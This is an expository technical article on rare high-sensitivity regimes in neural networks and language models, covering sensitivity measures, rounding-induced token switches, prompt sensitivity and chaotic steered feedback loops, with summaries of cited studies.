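# Rare high-sensitivity regimes in learned systems and why tests on typical inputs miss them

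## What sensitivity is and what makes a sensitive regime rare

In machine learning, the sensitivity of a system is the size of the change in its output divided by the size of the small input change that caused it. Learned systems, such as image classifiers and language models, get their rules from training on data rather than from a programmer. Each is a function f that takes a list of numbers x, such as pixel values or a numerical encoding of a text, and returns another list f(x), often one probability for each possible answer. After training, the same x always gives the same f(x). A language model's replies can still differ from run to run because f returns only probabilities, and a separate random draw picks the words.

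A learned system can respond only slightly to small changes almost everywhere but very strongly in a few places. A high-sensitivity regime is a set of inputs or internal states in which sensitivity far exceeds its usual value for that system. If the regime is rare enough, a tester who draws inputs the way users do can run thousands of tests without encountering it. "Sensitivity" and "rare" can each refer to several different quantities, so both terms need careful use.

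### Measures of sensitivity

The most direct measure takes an input x, adds a change δ, and computes

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). The result depends on x, on the direction of δ and on its size. Letting the size shrink to zero removes the last of these and leaves the directional derivative. For a direction v of length 1,

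D_v f(x) = the limit of [f(x + hv) − f(x)] / h as h goes to 0,

which is the rate at which the output starts to change as the input moves away from x along v.

The Jacobian J(x) collects these rates in one matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes as input j alone changes. Multiplying the matrix by a direction v gives the directional derivative, D_v f(x) = J(x)v. The largest singular value of the Jacobian is the greatest length that J(x)v can reach when v has length 1, which is the sensitivity at x in the worst direction. For a system with a single output, the Jacobian has one row, the gradient, and the worst-case sensitivity is the gradient's length.

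The Frobenius norm ‖J(x)‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, summarizes the same matrix as an average over directions. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) averaged this norm over test points and showed that if Gaussian noise with variance ε is added to every input coordinate, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J(x)‖_F². The worst case can be much larger than this average. For a system with one output and 784 inputs, the pixel count of a 28-by-28 image, such noise has a typical length of √(784ε) = 28√ε and moves the output by roughly √ε times the length of the gradient. A change of the same length along the gradient would move the output 28 times as far.

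All the measures so far belong to a single input. The Lipschitz constant covers a whole region:

L is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of different inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant of a function on a region is the smallest number L such that changing the input within the region never changes the output by more than L times the size of the input change. The constant is global if the region contains every possible input and local if it contains only the inputs near some point. Luo (2025) explains in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* that, for a differentiable function with one output on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the constant equals the largest gradient length in the region. The function x² has no finite global constant because its slope, 2x, grows without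 limit. Standard self-attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different positions in a text, has finite local constants but, as Luo notes, no finite global one.

Whether a change in output matters often depends on whether it flips a decision, and for that one needs the margin. The geometric margin of x is the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different decision. There is also a margin in the score. Suppose a classifier computes a number Φ(x) and answers yes if it is positive and no if it is negative; then |Φ(x)| is how far the score has to fall or rise. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, connect the two. Where Φ is linear around x, the shortest change that brings the score to zero has length

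|Φ(x)| / ‖∇Φ(x)‖,

the score margin divided by the length of the gradient. A score of 2 and a gradient of length 10 put the boundary 0.2 away. Replacing the gradient with the Lipschitz constant turns the estimate into a guarantee: no change shorter than |Φ(x)| / L can flip the answer. High sensitivity with a large margin may therefore be safe, and modest sensitivity with a tiny margin may not be.

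Some systems feed their output back in as the next input, as a weather model does when it steps forward hour by hour. For these the relevant measure is the Lyapunov exponent. Start two runs a tiny distance ‖δ₀‖ apart and let ‖δₜ‖ be their distance after t steps. The exponent is

λ = the limit of (1/t) ln(‖δₜ‖ / ‖δ₀‖) for a vanishingly small starting distance and a growing number of steps,

that is, the average rate per step at which a small difference grows (λ positive) or shrinks (λ negative). With λ = 0.1 the difference grows by about 11% per step, which sounds harmless, and after 100 steps it is about 22,000 times its original size. A bounded process with a positive exponent is chaotic.

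Derivatives don't apply to strings of bits, because a bit cannot change by a small amount. Instead, the sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given string is usually defined as the number of positions at which flipping one bit changes the answer. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the average, maximum and minimum of this count over all strings of a given length. They add the full sensitivity profile, which lists how many strings have each possible count. The profile is the most informative of these for rare regimes, because two functions with similar averages can have very different profiles.

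### What a test on typical inputs computes

An evaluation normally scores the system on a sample of inputs and reports the mean. Luo writes the true risk as E[loss(f(x), y)], the expected loss over the input distribution, where y is the right answer and the loss is a number that grows with the error. The test computes the empirical risk, which is the mean loss on m sampled cases. As m grows, the empirical risk approaches the true risk, which is itself an average weighted by the probability of each input. A Lipschitz constant depends on where the function is steepest, however rarely inputs fall there. A larger test set therefore gives a better estimate of the average loss but no assurance about the maximum steepness.

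A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the two can be. Let

f(x) = sigmoid(1000(x − 4)), with sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)),

and let x follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here the factor of 1000 makes it almost a step: f(3.995) is about 0.007 and f(4.005) is about 0.993.

The slope is f′(x) = 1000 · f(x) · (1 − f(x)). The product f(1 − f) reaches its maximum of one quarter when f is one half, so the slope peaks at 250, at x = 4. (Luo proves the value of one quarter for the plain sigmoid and corrects an earlier paper that gave 1.) The slope exceeds 1 when the product exceeds 0.001. This happens when 1000(x − 4) is between −6.9 and 6.9, so x must lie between about 3.993 and 4.007, a band roughly 0.014 wide. The density of the normal distribution at 4 is e^(−8)/√(2π), or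 about 0.000134. Multiplying the width by the density gives a probability of about 1.8 in a million that x falls in this band.

The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent random tests lands in the band is 1 − (1 − 0.0000018)^10,000, or about 2%. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 375,000 tests, and reaching 95% takes about 1.6 million.

The output rises by 1 in total, almost all of it near x = 4, so the mean slope under the normal distribution is very close to the density there, 0.000134. The maximum slope is almost two million times larger. Most samples of 10,000 inputs would underestimate even this small mean, because the largest input in such a sample is typically around 3.8, where the slope is practically zero.

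About 27% of test sets of this size contain an input above 4, where the output is 1 instead of 0. A tester who compares outputs in such a set can infer a step between the inputs that give 0 and those that give 1, even though the slope at every sampled point is negligible. A tester who relied on the slopes alone would badly misjudge the distance to the step. At x = 3.9, with a decision threshold of one half, dividing the score margin by the gradient puts the boundary about 10⁴⁰ units away, but the true distance is 0.1.

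*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) examines CLEVER, a method that estimates a lower bound on the size of the input change needed to fool a model. It finds that the estimate is too large under gradient masking, a condition in which the slopes near an input are a poor guide to what a slightly larger change can do. As Goodfellow puts it, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The largest slope in a sample has the same weakness, because the true maximum is at least that large but could be larger by any amount.

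Whether the example has a rare regime also depends on what is taken as the output. The probability has one, but the raw score before the sigmoid, 1000(x − 4), has a sensitivity of 1000 at every input. Novak and colleagues faced the same choice and measured the Jacobian of class probabilities, after finding that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well.

### Rare locations, rare directions and rare outcomes

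The sigmoid is a case of rare locations, where few inputs are sensitive. The majority function on strings of bits, which answers 1 if more than half of the bits are 1, is another case, though its sensitive inputs are less rare. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, point out that almost all of its inputs have sensitivity zero, while the nearly balanced ones have a sensitivity proportional to their length. For strings of 10,001 bits, about 1.6% of inputs are close enough to balanced that flipping one bit can change the answer, and each of those has 5,001 such bits. The average sensitivity is about 80, a value that no input has. A sample of a few hundred random strings would include some sensitive ones.

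Rarity also depends on the input distribution. If x in the sigmoid example followed a normal distribution centred on 4 instead of 0, one input in about 180 would fall in the steep band, and 10,000 tests would hit it about 55 times, even though the function is the same. Novak and colleagues give the example of x³ sin(x), which looks far more complicated than x but is practically constant between −0.01 and 0.01. They found something similar in trained networks. They took a network that classified all its training images of handwritten digits correctly and measured its sensitivity along closed loops through the space of possible images, some random and some passing through three training images. The network was much less sensitive near the training images than away from them. This suggests that testing on inputs that resemble the training data can make a function look less sensitive overall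 than it is, though the result may not carry over to every architecture because their networks were all simple and fully connected.

With rare directions, many inputs are sensitive, perhaps all of them, but only to a few of the possible changes. Consider a function that returns the first bit of a string and ignores the rest. Kövér and colleagues list its average, minimum and maximum sensitivity as 1, meaning that exactly one flip changes the answer at every string. In a string of 10,001 bits, a flip at a random position has a 1 in 10,001 chance of being that one. Collecting more strings does not improve those odds, because the sensitive bit is in the same place in every string. A test has to vary which bit it flips. The gradient in 784 dimensions is the continuous counterpart. The best-known instances are adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen by search. Szegedy, Zaremba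 and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, constructed them for every image they tried.

An outcome can be rare without the system being sensitive to its input. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question with probability 1 in 100,000. Someone who asks the same question 10,000 times has roughly a 10% chance of seeing that answer, and the probability might hardly change if the question were reworded. A system that ignored its input and drew replies at random from a fixed list would have zero sensitivity and could still have rare outcomes. The elicitation probability of a behaviour is the chance that a fixed query produces it. This probability can be sensitive to the query's wording, in which case an outcome that is rare for one input may be common for a neighbouring one.

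### Sensitivity and error

None of these measures uses the correct answer. Sensitivity is how much the system's output changes between nearby inputs, whereas error is how far the output is from the correct answer, so either can occur without the other.

Parity is the standard example of sensitivity without error. The parity function indicates whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, so flipping any bit changes the correct answer. As Kozachinskiy and colleagues observe, it has the greatest possible average sensitivity. A program that computes parity perfectly must have this same sensitivity, and making it less sensitive would introduce errors.

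A classifier that answers "panda" to every picture makes errors without being sensitive. Changing the input never changes its answer, and it is wrong about every picture of something else. Adversarial examples, in the usual definition, involve both error and sensitivity. Petersen and Zech require that the classifier be right about an input x and wrong about a nearby input x′, and that both inputs have the same true class. A classifier that is wrong about every input therefore has no adversarial examples.

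The sigmoid illustrates both situations. Let the system answer yes when f(x) exceeds one half, and suppose the right answer changes from no to yes exactly at 4. The steep band is then in the right place, and the system makes no mistakes. Now suppose the right answer changes at 4.1 instead. The system then gets every input between 4 and 4.1 wrong. An input falls in that stretch with probability about 11 in a million, six times the probability for the steep band, and the slope is below 1 over more than nine tenths of the stretch. A tester who looked only for steep slopes would find the edge of the error region at 4 but miss the one at 4.1, where the right answer changes and the system's answer stays the same.

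## How one pass through a network amplifies a small change

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. A final matrix converts the list at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. One run through these steps is called a forward pass. A small change to an embedding can grow, shrink or disappear before it reaches the logits, and even a change that reaches them may not alter the chosen token.

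### Stretching from layer to layer

Each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, write the transformer as a chain of such additions. If hₖ is the state that enters layer k and fₖ(hₖ) is what the layer adds, then

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + fₖ(hₖ), with the Jacobian Jₖ = I + ∂fₖ/∂hₖ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes these matrices exactly for the layers of Llama, OLMo and Gemma models. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of L layers is the product

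J = J_L · … · J₂ · J₁.

The largest singular value of a product of matrices is at most the product of their largest singular values. If each of 32 layers can stretch a perturbation by at most a factor of 1.2, the whole stack can stretch one by at most 1.2³², or about 340. With a factor of 1.5 per layer, the limit is about 430,000.

A perturbation reaches that limit only if it leaves each layer pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a largest singular value of 2, but together they leave every perturbation unchanged.

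*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measures how much small perturbations are stretched in Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots from different points in training. Over training, single layers became more sensitive, but the directions in which successive layers expand became less aligned, so the full pass stretched perturbations only moderately. Multiplying the layers' worst-case stretches can therefore greatly overstate the worst case for the whole network. It overstates the effect of a random perturbation even more, which is why *Chaos in reason* (2026) computes both a component's largest singular value and its average stretch over random directions.

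Some evidence suggests that changes grow mainly in the deeper layers. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) changes single coordinates of the internal state while a model processes "Cats are animals", and finds that the effect mostly shrinks in shallow layers and grows in deeper ones. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) finds that Llama 3.1 8B partly corrects perturbations to its state, most reliably in the lower layers. Both results concern changes much larger than a rounding error, and very small changes can behave differently.

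When a text has more than one token, the state h must include the lists at all positions, because attention carries a change at one position to later positions. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a product of single-position matrices is complete only when the input is a single token.

### From a continuous change to a different token

Up to the logits, and in exact arithmetic, everything is continuous. The jump comes when the system has to commit to one token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the token with the largest logit. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a switch. Let a be the leading token, z(a) its logit and Δz(a) the change that a perturbation makes to that logit. The choice switches if and only if some rival b satisfies

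Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b).

In other words, the rival has to gain more on the leader than it was trailing by. A perturbation that raises all logits equally changes nothing, however large it is. If the top two logits are nearly tied, almost any perturbation that favours the runner-up is enough. (When the system samples its tokens instead, the same perturbation only shifts the odds a little.)

Rounding in computer arithmetic introduces such perturbations. The 16-bit format BF16, common in language models, can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding them one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the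 gap and the sum rounds back down. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it handles at once, so the same model can produce slightly different logits for the same text.

In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The first lead, 5.84 percentage points, corresponds to a logit difference of only 0.125, which is exactly one rounding step for BF16 numbers between 16 and 32.

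Such switches can affect a model's measured accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across these combinations was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format FP32.

Du and colleagues tested whether a large error or a small margin between the top two logits determines when the chosen token switches. They gave the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama 100 school mathematics problems, once in BF16 and once in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. The two runs produced different texts for 59 problems. The error accumulated in the layers was about the same whether the texts diverged (1.02 on average) or agreed (1.14). The median margin was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged and about 5.9 at the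 comparison steps where they agreed. In 30 of the 59 divergent cases, the top two logits were exactly tied.

Part of that contrast follows from the design, since a small perturbation can switch the token only where the margin is small. The equal errors are more informative, and an intervention supports the same explanation. Whenever the margin fell below 0.001, Du and colleagues recomputed the last matrix multiplication in 32 bits. This raised the share of identical texts from 41% to 63%, and recomputing just the top two logits worked equally well. Many of the remaining divergences began at larger margins, as expected, since rounding typically changed the difference between two logits by about 0.037.

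Margins below 0.001 occurred at only 0.7% to 1.4% of steps, but a 256-token answer would contain two to four such steps on average. Once one token switches, the model generates the rest of the answer from different text.

Different text is not necessarily worse. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on programming tasks in BF16 and FP16, the two formats produced identical text for 26% of tasks, but the programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 98%. On 100 mathematics problems, the model solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 others only in FP16. These differences nearly cancelled out in its total scores, which were 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16.

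### Three regimes of perturbation size

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about rounding in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, describing language models as operating "at the boundary of numerical chaos". They base this on experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in 32-bit arithmetic.

Their measure is the directional condition number, ‖J(x)v‖, which is the length of the directional derivative along v. The output f(x) is the final hidden state, the list of numbers just before the matrix that produces the logits. They estimate the condition number with a small step ε:

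D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε.

In exact arithmetic, D would approach ‖J(x)v‖ as ε shrinks. On a real computer, how D behaves depends on the size of ε, and Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

In the constant regime, the perturbation is so small that rounding removes it and the output stays identical to the last bit. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so most changes well below that size are rounded away immediately. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the largest perturbation that left the output unchanged averaged about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ over 4,096 directions.

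Slightly larger perturbations fall in the chaotic regime, where a few coordinates round differently and those differences spread through the layers along with new rounding errors. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, growth was similar in the most sensitive direction, the least sensitive ones and a random one. "Chaotic" is a loose term here, because a single pass through a fixed number of layers has no long-run growth rate and so no Lyapunov exponent in the usual sense.

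At ε = 0.1, in the signal-dominated regime, the effect of the perturbation outweighs the rounding errors, so the directions broadly follow the order of their singular values, as the Jacobian predicts. The same pattern appeared in BF16, where the boundaries between regimes moved to larger perturbations, and in 64-bit arithmetic, where they moved to smaller ones.

To see how common the effect is, Islam and colleagues moved the embeddings of many prompts along a sensitive direction in tiny steps. At each step they divided the change in the hidden state by the step size. The prompts were questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and harmful requests from AdvBench.

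| Model and dataset | Prompts | Median slope | Mean slope | Maximum drift of hidden state | Mean margin between top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 100 | 0.0 | 3.78 million | 0.0001 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 100 | 0.0 | 8.84 million | 0.015 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 10 | 0.0 | 0.68 million | 0.0003 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.0 | 0.26 million | 0.0003 | 0.98 |

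A median of zero and a mean in the millions indicate that most steps change nothing and a few cause a large jump. The paper also concludes that GPT-OSS is the more stable model, partly because of its higher margins. The evidence for this is weak because the paper uses only 10 prompts per dataset and the margins on AdvBench are practically equal.

### Whether the jumps change the text

The slopes are enormous because each one is a change in the hidden state divided by a tiny step size. If the hidden state jumps once, by 0.00004, in a sweep of 1,000 steps of 10⁻¹⁴ each, the slope is 4 billion at the jump and zero at the other 999 steps, so the median slope is zero and the mean is 4 million. Halving the step size would double the slope at the jump, but the hidden state would still move by only 0.00004.

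Another experiment in the same paper confirms that the extreme slopes come from rounding, not from the function the network approximates. For the prompt about France, the largest singular value of the Jacobian was 615, but a single estimate with a small step gave more than 900. Adding random noise of size 10⁻⁹ and averaging 100 runs lowered the estimate to about 600. A sensitivity of 615 is high, but Llama's mean slopes in the table are about 6,000 and 14,000 times higher.

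A jump in the hidden state changes the next token only if it raises another token's logit above that of the leading token. If w_a and w_b are the rows of the final matrix for the leading token and its competitor, a change Δh in the hidden state changes the margin between their logits by (w_a − w_b) · Δh, which is at most ‖w_a − w_b‖ · ‖Δh‖. In the most volatile case, Llama on TruthfulQA, the maximum drift was 0.0146 and the smallest margin in the results table was 0.50. Reversing that margin would require ‖w_a − w_b‖ to be at least 34, even if the jump pointed in exactly the right direction.

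Measurements by Du and colleagues suggest that, for an ordinary prompt in 32-bit arithmetic, these jumps should almost never change the next token. In TinyLlama, a difference of 0.92 in the hidden state changed a typical logit by 0.026. At that rate, a drift of 0.0146 would change a logit by about 0.0004, roughly a thousandth of the margin. However, Llama's matrix is different, and the table's figures appear to be averages over prompts, so a few prompts may have been much closer to a tie.

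Tiny changes to an input can change the predicted token when the top two logits are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues altered the embedding of a prompt about France until its top two logits were almost equal. They then varied the embedding along two directions, from −10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸ in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded the winning token at each of about 40,000 grid points. The winner differed in around 16% of adjacent pairs of points, and the grid split into roughly 800 separate regions. A single straight boundary would separate less than 1% of adjacent pairs. The pattern was much the same in a plane that included the least sensitive direction.

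This is a high-sensitivity regime for the choice of token, but a constructed one. Islam and colleagues say that the top token would normally have a clear lead on this prompt, and they don't measure how often near-ties arise in ordinary use. They also suggest that rounding explains why systems of several cooperating language models failed on 23% to 31% of tasks in earlier studies, but they did not test such systems. Their finding that higher precision moves the regimes without removing them is compatible with the near-perfect reproducibility that Yuan and colleagues found in FP32, because finer rounding makes the jumps smaller, so fewer margins are small enough for a jump to overturn.

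### Rewordings with the same meaning

Users rarely alter an embedding by 10⁻¹⁰, but they constantly phrase the same request in different ways. Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's output depends on such differences in wording. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the network as a straight line near one prompt. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two wordings produce at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability of token y, usually the correct answer. Then

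log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀),

and the size of the right-hand side is at most

‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

the length of the gradient times the distance between the states. Two wordings are sure to give similar answers, on this account, if the network brings their states close together or if the gradient is small.

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using 12 prompt templates with the same meaning. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the states of equivalent prompts grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but the product of distance and gradient still rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison tended to draw images of the same class together, at least through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording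 because they push equivalent prompts apart.

The bound is weaker than it looks. It omits the remainder of the Taylor expansion, which is negligible only over short distances, and a distance of 70 is not short. It also assumes that the change points along the gradient, but in thousands of dimensions a typical change points mostly in other directions. The bound's rise through the layers does not show that sensitivity is rising. The difference in output probability between two given prompts is the same whichever layer the expansion starts from, so the larger bounds are only looser.

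Liu and Chu compared the bound, averaged over layers, with an existing measure called PromptSensiScore, which is the share of template pairs for each question in which one template leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. Within each model family, the two rose together. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong but give no coefficient in their discussion, and each family has only two or three members. The result supports using the bound to roughly rank related models, but not to predict how much a particular rewording will matter.

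They also tried to show that the distance between states causes the sensitivity. They copied the hidden state from one wording into the forward pass of the other and let the remaining layers run. For Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway and to 0.73 at three quarters. In terms of probability, that is a fall from a factor of about 12 to about 2. However, copying part of one computation into another should make the results more alike anyway, and more so the later it happens. The difference also didn't fall to zero, as it would have if the copy had included everything the later layers use. Presumably the other positions in the text still carried the original wording.

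In most of the paper's comparisons, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. The main text and an appendix contradict each other on whether changing the order of a template has a larger effect than replacing words with synonyms.

### How sensitivity is spread over prompts

Rewording a prompt can change a model's score a lot. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, including one in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored about 9% with its worst prompt and 45 percentage points higher with its best. In the same model family, the largest model had a slightly wider spread across prompts than the smallest, even though its average score was higher.

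Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, reach a different conclusion about size. They applied their own measure to 50 open models and found lower sensitivity in larger models and in those with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). The two results may not conflict, because Qin and colleagues measure how much a rewording changes interactions, the joint effects of groups of input words on the output, rather than scores. The interactions sometimes changed severely while the answer stayed the same, so a test that compares only answers can miss an internal change that hasn't yet crossed a margin.

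Sensitivity also differs between prompts within one model. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset for predicting which questions will be sensitive to slight rewording. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyses 132,000 prompt variations and finds that prompts with higher average performance are also more stable. This may be partly arithmetic. If every answer is either right or wrong, the variance at an average score of p is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.09 at 90%.

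The effects of random rewordings don't necessarily cancel out. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, show that rewordings can shift a model's average output away from its output for the original prompt. Similarly, the function x² has zero slope at x = 0, but any change from there raises the output, so random changes raise the average. Zhou and colleagues bound the total deviation by the shift in average output plus a random-scatter term proportional to the Lipschitz constant.

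Zhou and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant can't guarantee robustness by itself. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the constant also limits the shift that a change in the prompt can cause. But real language models have large Lipschitz constants, if they have them at all, so the shift is worth measuring separately. They measured it with 200 variations of each of 200 prompts per task, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They kept only tasks on which the variations had lowered performance by more than 1%, so their results don't indicate how common such shifts are across tasks in general.

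## How feedback amplifies small changes over many steps

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how far it can stretch a small change. There is no such limit when a system's output becomes part of its next input. A language model appends each new token to the text that it processes next, and a robot's controller has to deal with the position that its own last movement produced. Each step then acts on whatever difference the earlier steps left behind. If F is the function for one step and DF its Jacobian, a small difference δ₀ turns after t steps into

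δₜ ≈ DF(xₜ₋₁) · … · DF(x₁) · DF(x₀) · δ₀,

and its length grows roughly as

‖δₜ‖ ≈ ‖δ₀‖ · e^(λt),

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, measured an exponent of 0.091 per step in one language-model loop. In 64-bit arithmetic, two runs that add the same numbers in a different order start out differing by about 1 part in 10¹⁶. At that rate of growth, the difference reaches order one when e^(0.091t) = 10¹⁶, so t = 36.8 / 0.091, or about 405 steps. Nobody would notice it for most of that time, because after 300 steps it is still only about 0.00007.

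Higher precision doesn't delay the separation much, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the starting difference. A starting difference a thousand times smaller postpones the separation by 76 steps. The exponent matters more. At 0.30 to 0.88 per step, the largest values Jones found in unsteered models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the same rounding difference leads to separation in only 42 to 123 steps.

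The exponential formula stops applying once the difference is as large as the region in which the system moves. The exponent is also a long-run average, and the stretch in single steps predicts it poorly. Jones describes a loop that repeats every eight steps. Each step stretches some direction by a factor between 1.2 and 21, but every direction shrinks over the whole cycle because later steps squeeze what earlier ones stretched. In a sample of 24 settings, averaging the worst-case stretch of single steps gave the right sign for the exponent in only 13. Multiplying the Jacobians of 16 successive steps before taking the worst case gave the right sign in 22.

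### A loop that feeds back an average token

In ordinary generation, a language model chooses one token and feeds it into the next step. Soft Thinking, a recent method, instead feeds in the average of all candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times that of "dog", which is not the embedding of any word.

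Jones studied a stripped-down version of this loop, mostly in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model whose embeddings have 896 numbers. A fixed prompt comes first, followed by a single vector x. One step replaces x with

F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x) eₜ, with p(x) = softmax(z(x)/T),

where eₜ is the embedding of token t, z(x) are the logits and T is the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even when it is high and more concentrated when it is low. The new vector takes the place of the old one, and the prompt stays as it was. Because neither the prompt nor the length of the input ever changes, every step applies the same function, and the standard mathematics of repeated maps applies.

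The second setting is the steering strength α. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state during the forward pass, and α is the size of that vector as a fraction of the size of a typical internal state. For the vector, Jones mainly used the difference between the average states for eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones.

The derivative of one step has three factors:

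DF(x) = (1/T) · Σ · J.

J is the Jacobian of the transformer, which gives the change in the final hidden state for a small change in x. Σ (here a matrix, not a sum) is the covariance of the token embeddings, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. With only two candidates, its largest singular value is p(1 − p)‖e₁ − e₂‖². At even odds that is a quarter of the squared distance between the embeddings, and at 99 to 1 it is about a hundredth. A close contest between two dissimilar tokens therefore makes the loop sensitive, much as a near-tie between logits makes the choice of token sensitive in a single pass. The factor 1/T multiplies the whole product. (This form holds for models that use the same embeddings for input and output. In other models Σ combines the two sets.)

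Both high and low temperatures can limit amplification. If T is high, 1/T is small, and Jones proves that above a certain temperature the loop always settles on a single fixed point. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, so its threshold for this model is 2,700 or more, far above any temperature at which chaos appeared without steering. If T is low, one token usually takes nearly all the probability, and Σ vanishes faster than 1/T grows. This argument fails when the top tokens are almost exactly tied. In four long sweeps without steering, chaos appeared only between temperatures of about 0.63 and 1.9, with periodic stretches in between.

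Steering seems to cause chaos in the small model mainly by making tokens compete. Jones split the growth at each step into a part from the transformer and a part from converting the hidden state into an average embedding. The conversion stretched differences about 13 times more per step in chaotic settings than in nearly unsteered ones at the same temperature, while the transformer's part hardly differed. A related test on a model with 7 billion parameters did not confirm this, since the estimated effect was small and could have been zero. The transformer is still necessary for chaos, because if it passed x straight through, each step would lower an energy function and the small model's loop could neither cycle nor become chaotic.

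### Periodic and chaotic settings

Jones mapped a region of the settings on a 512 by 512 grid, where each cell had a different combination of steering strength and temperature. For each cell, he discarded the first 300 steps and measured the next 300. He counted a cell as chaotic if the exponent exceeded 0.001 and the state did not repeat with any period up to 32. About 30% of the cells met this criterion. Most of the others settled into repeating text.

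A loop that hasn't settled into a periodic orbit after a few hundred steps may still do so later. Jones therefore ran a random sample of 192 chaotic cells for 100,000 steps, and 143 of them (74%) still hadn't settled. In this sample and a similar one from a wider map, the loops that did settle took between 600 and 97,500 steps.

Periodic and chaotic settings lie close together. At a temperature of 0.70 and a steering strength of 0.0642, the loop repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". When the steering strength is raised to 0.0652, the loop becomes chaotic, with an exponent of 0.095, and alternates irregularly between "The question" and "The existence". The two steering strengths differ by a thousandth of the size of a typical internal state.

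As the steering strength rises, the period of the three-step loop doubles repeatedly, to 6 steps, then 12, 24 and so on, at ever shorter intervals of strength, until chaos sets in. In simple one-variable maps with a smooth single hump, the ratio of successive intervals approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692. The last ratio Jones measured was 4.6688. He also used only the model's derivatives to predict how long the loop stays near a periodic orbit that has just disappeared. He counted each round of the vanished orbit as one step, and 42 of his 48 predictions were within one step of the count. The other six all concerned the same orbit and were 3% to 5% too long.

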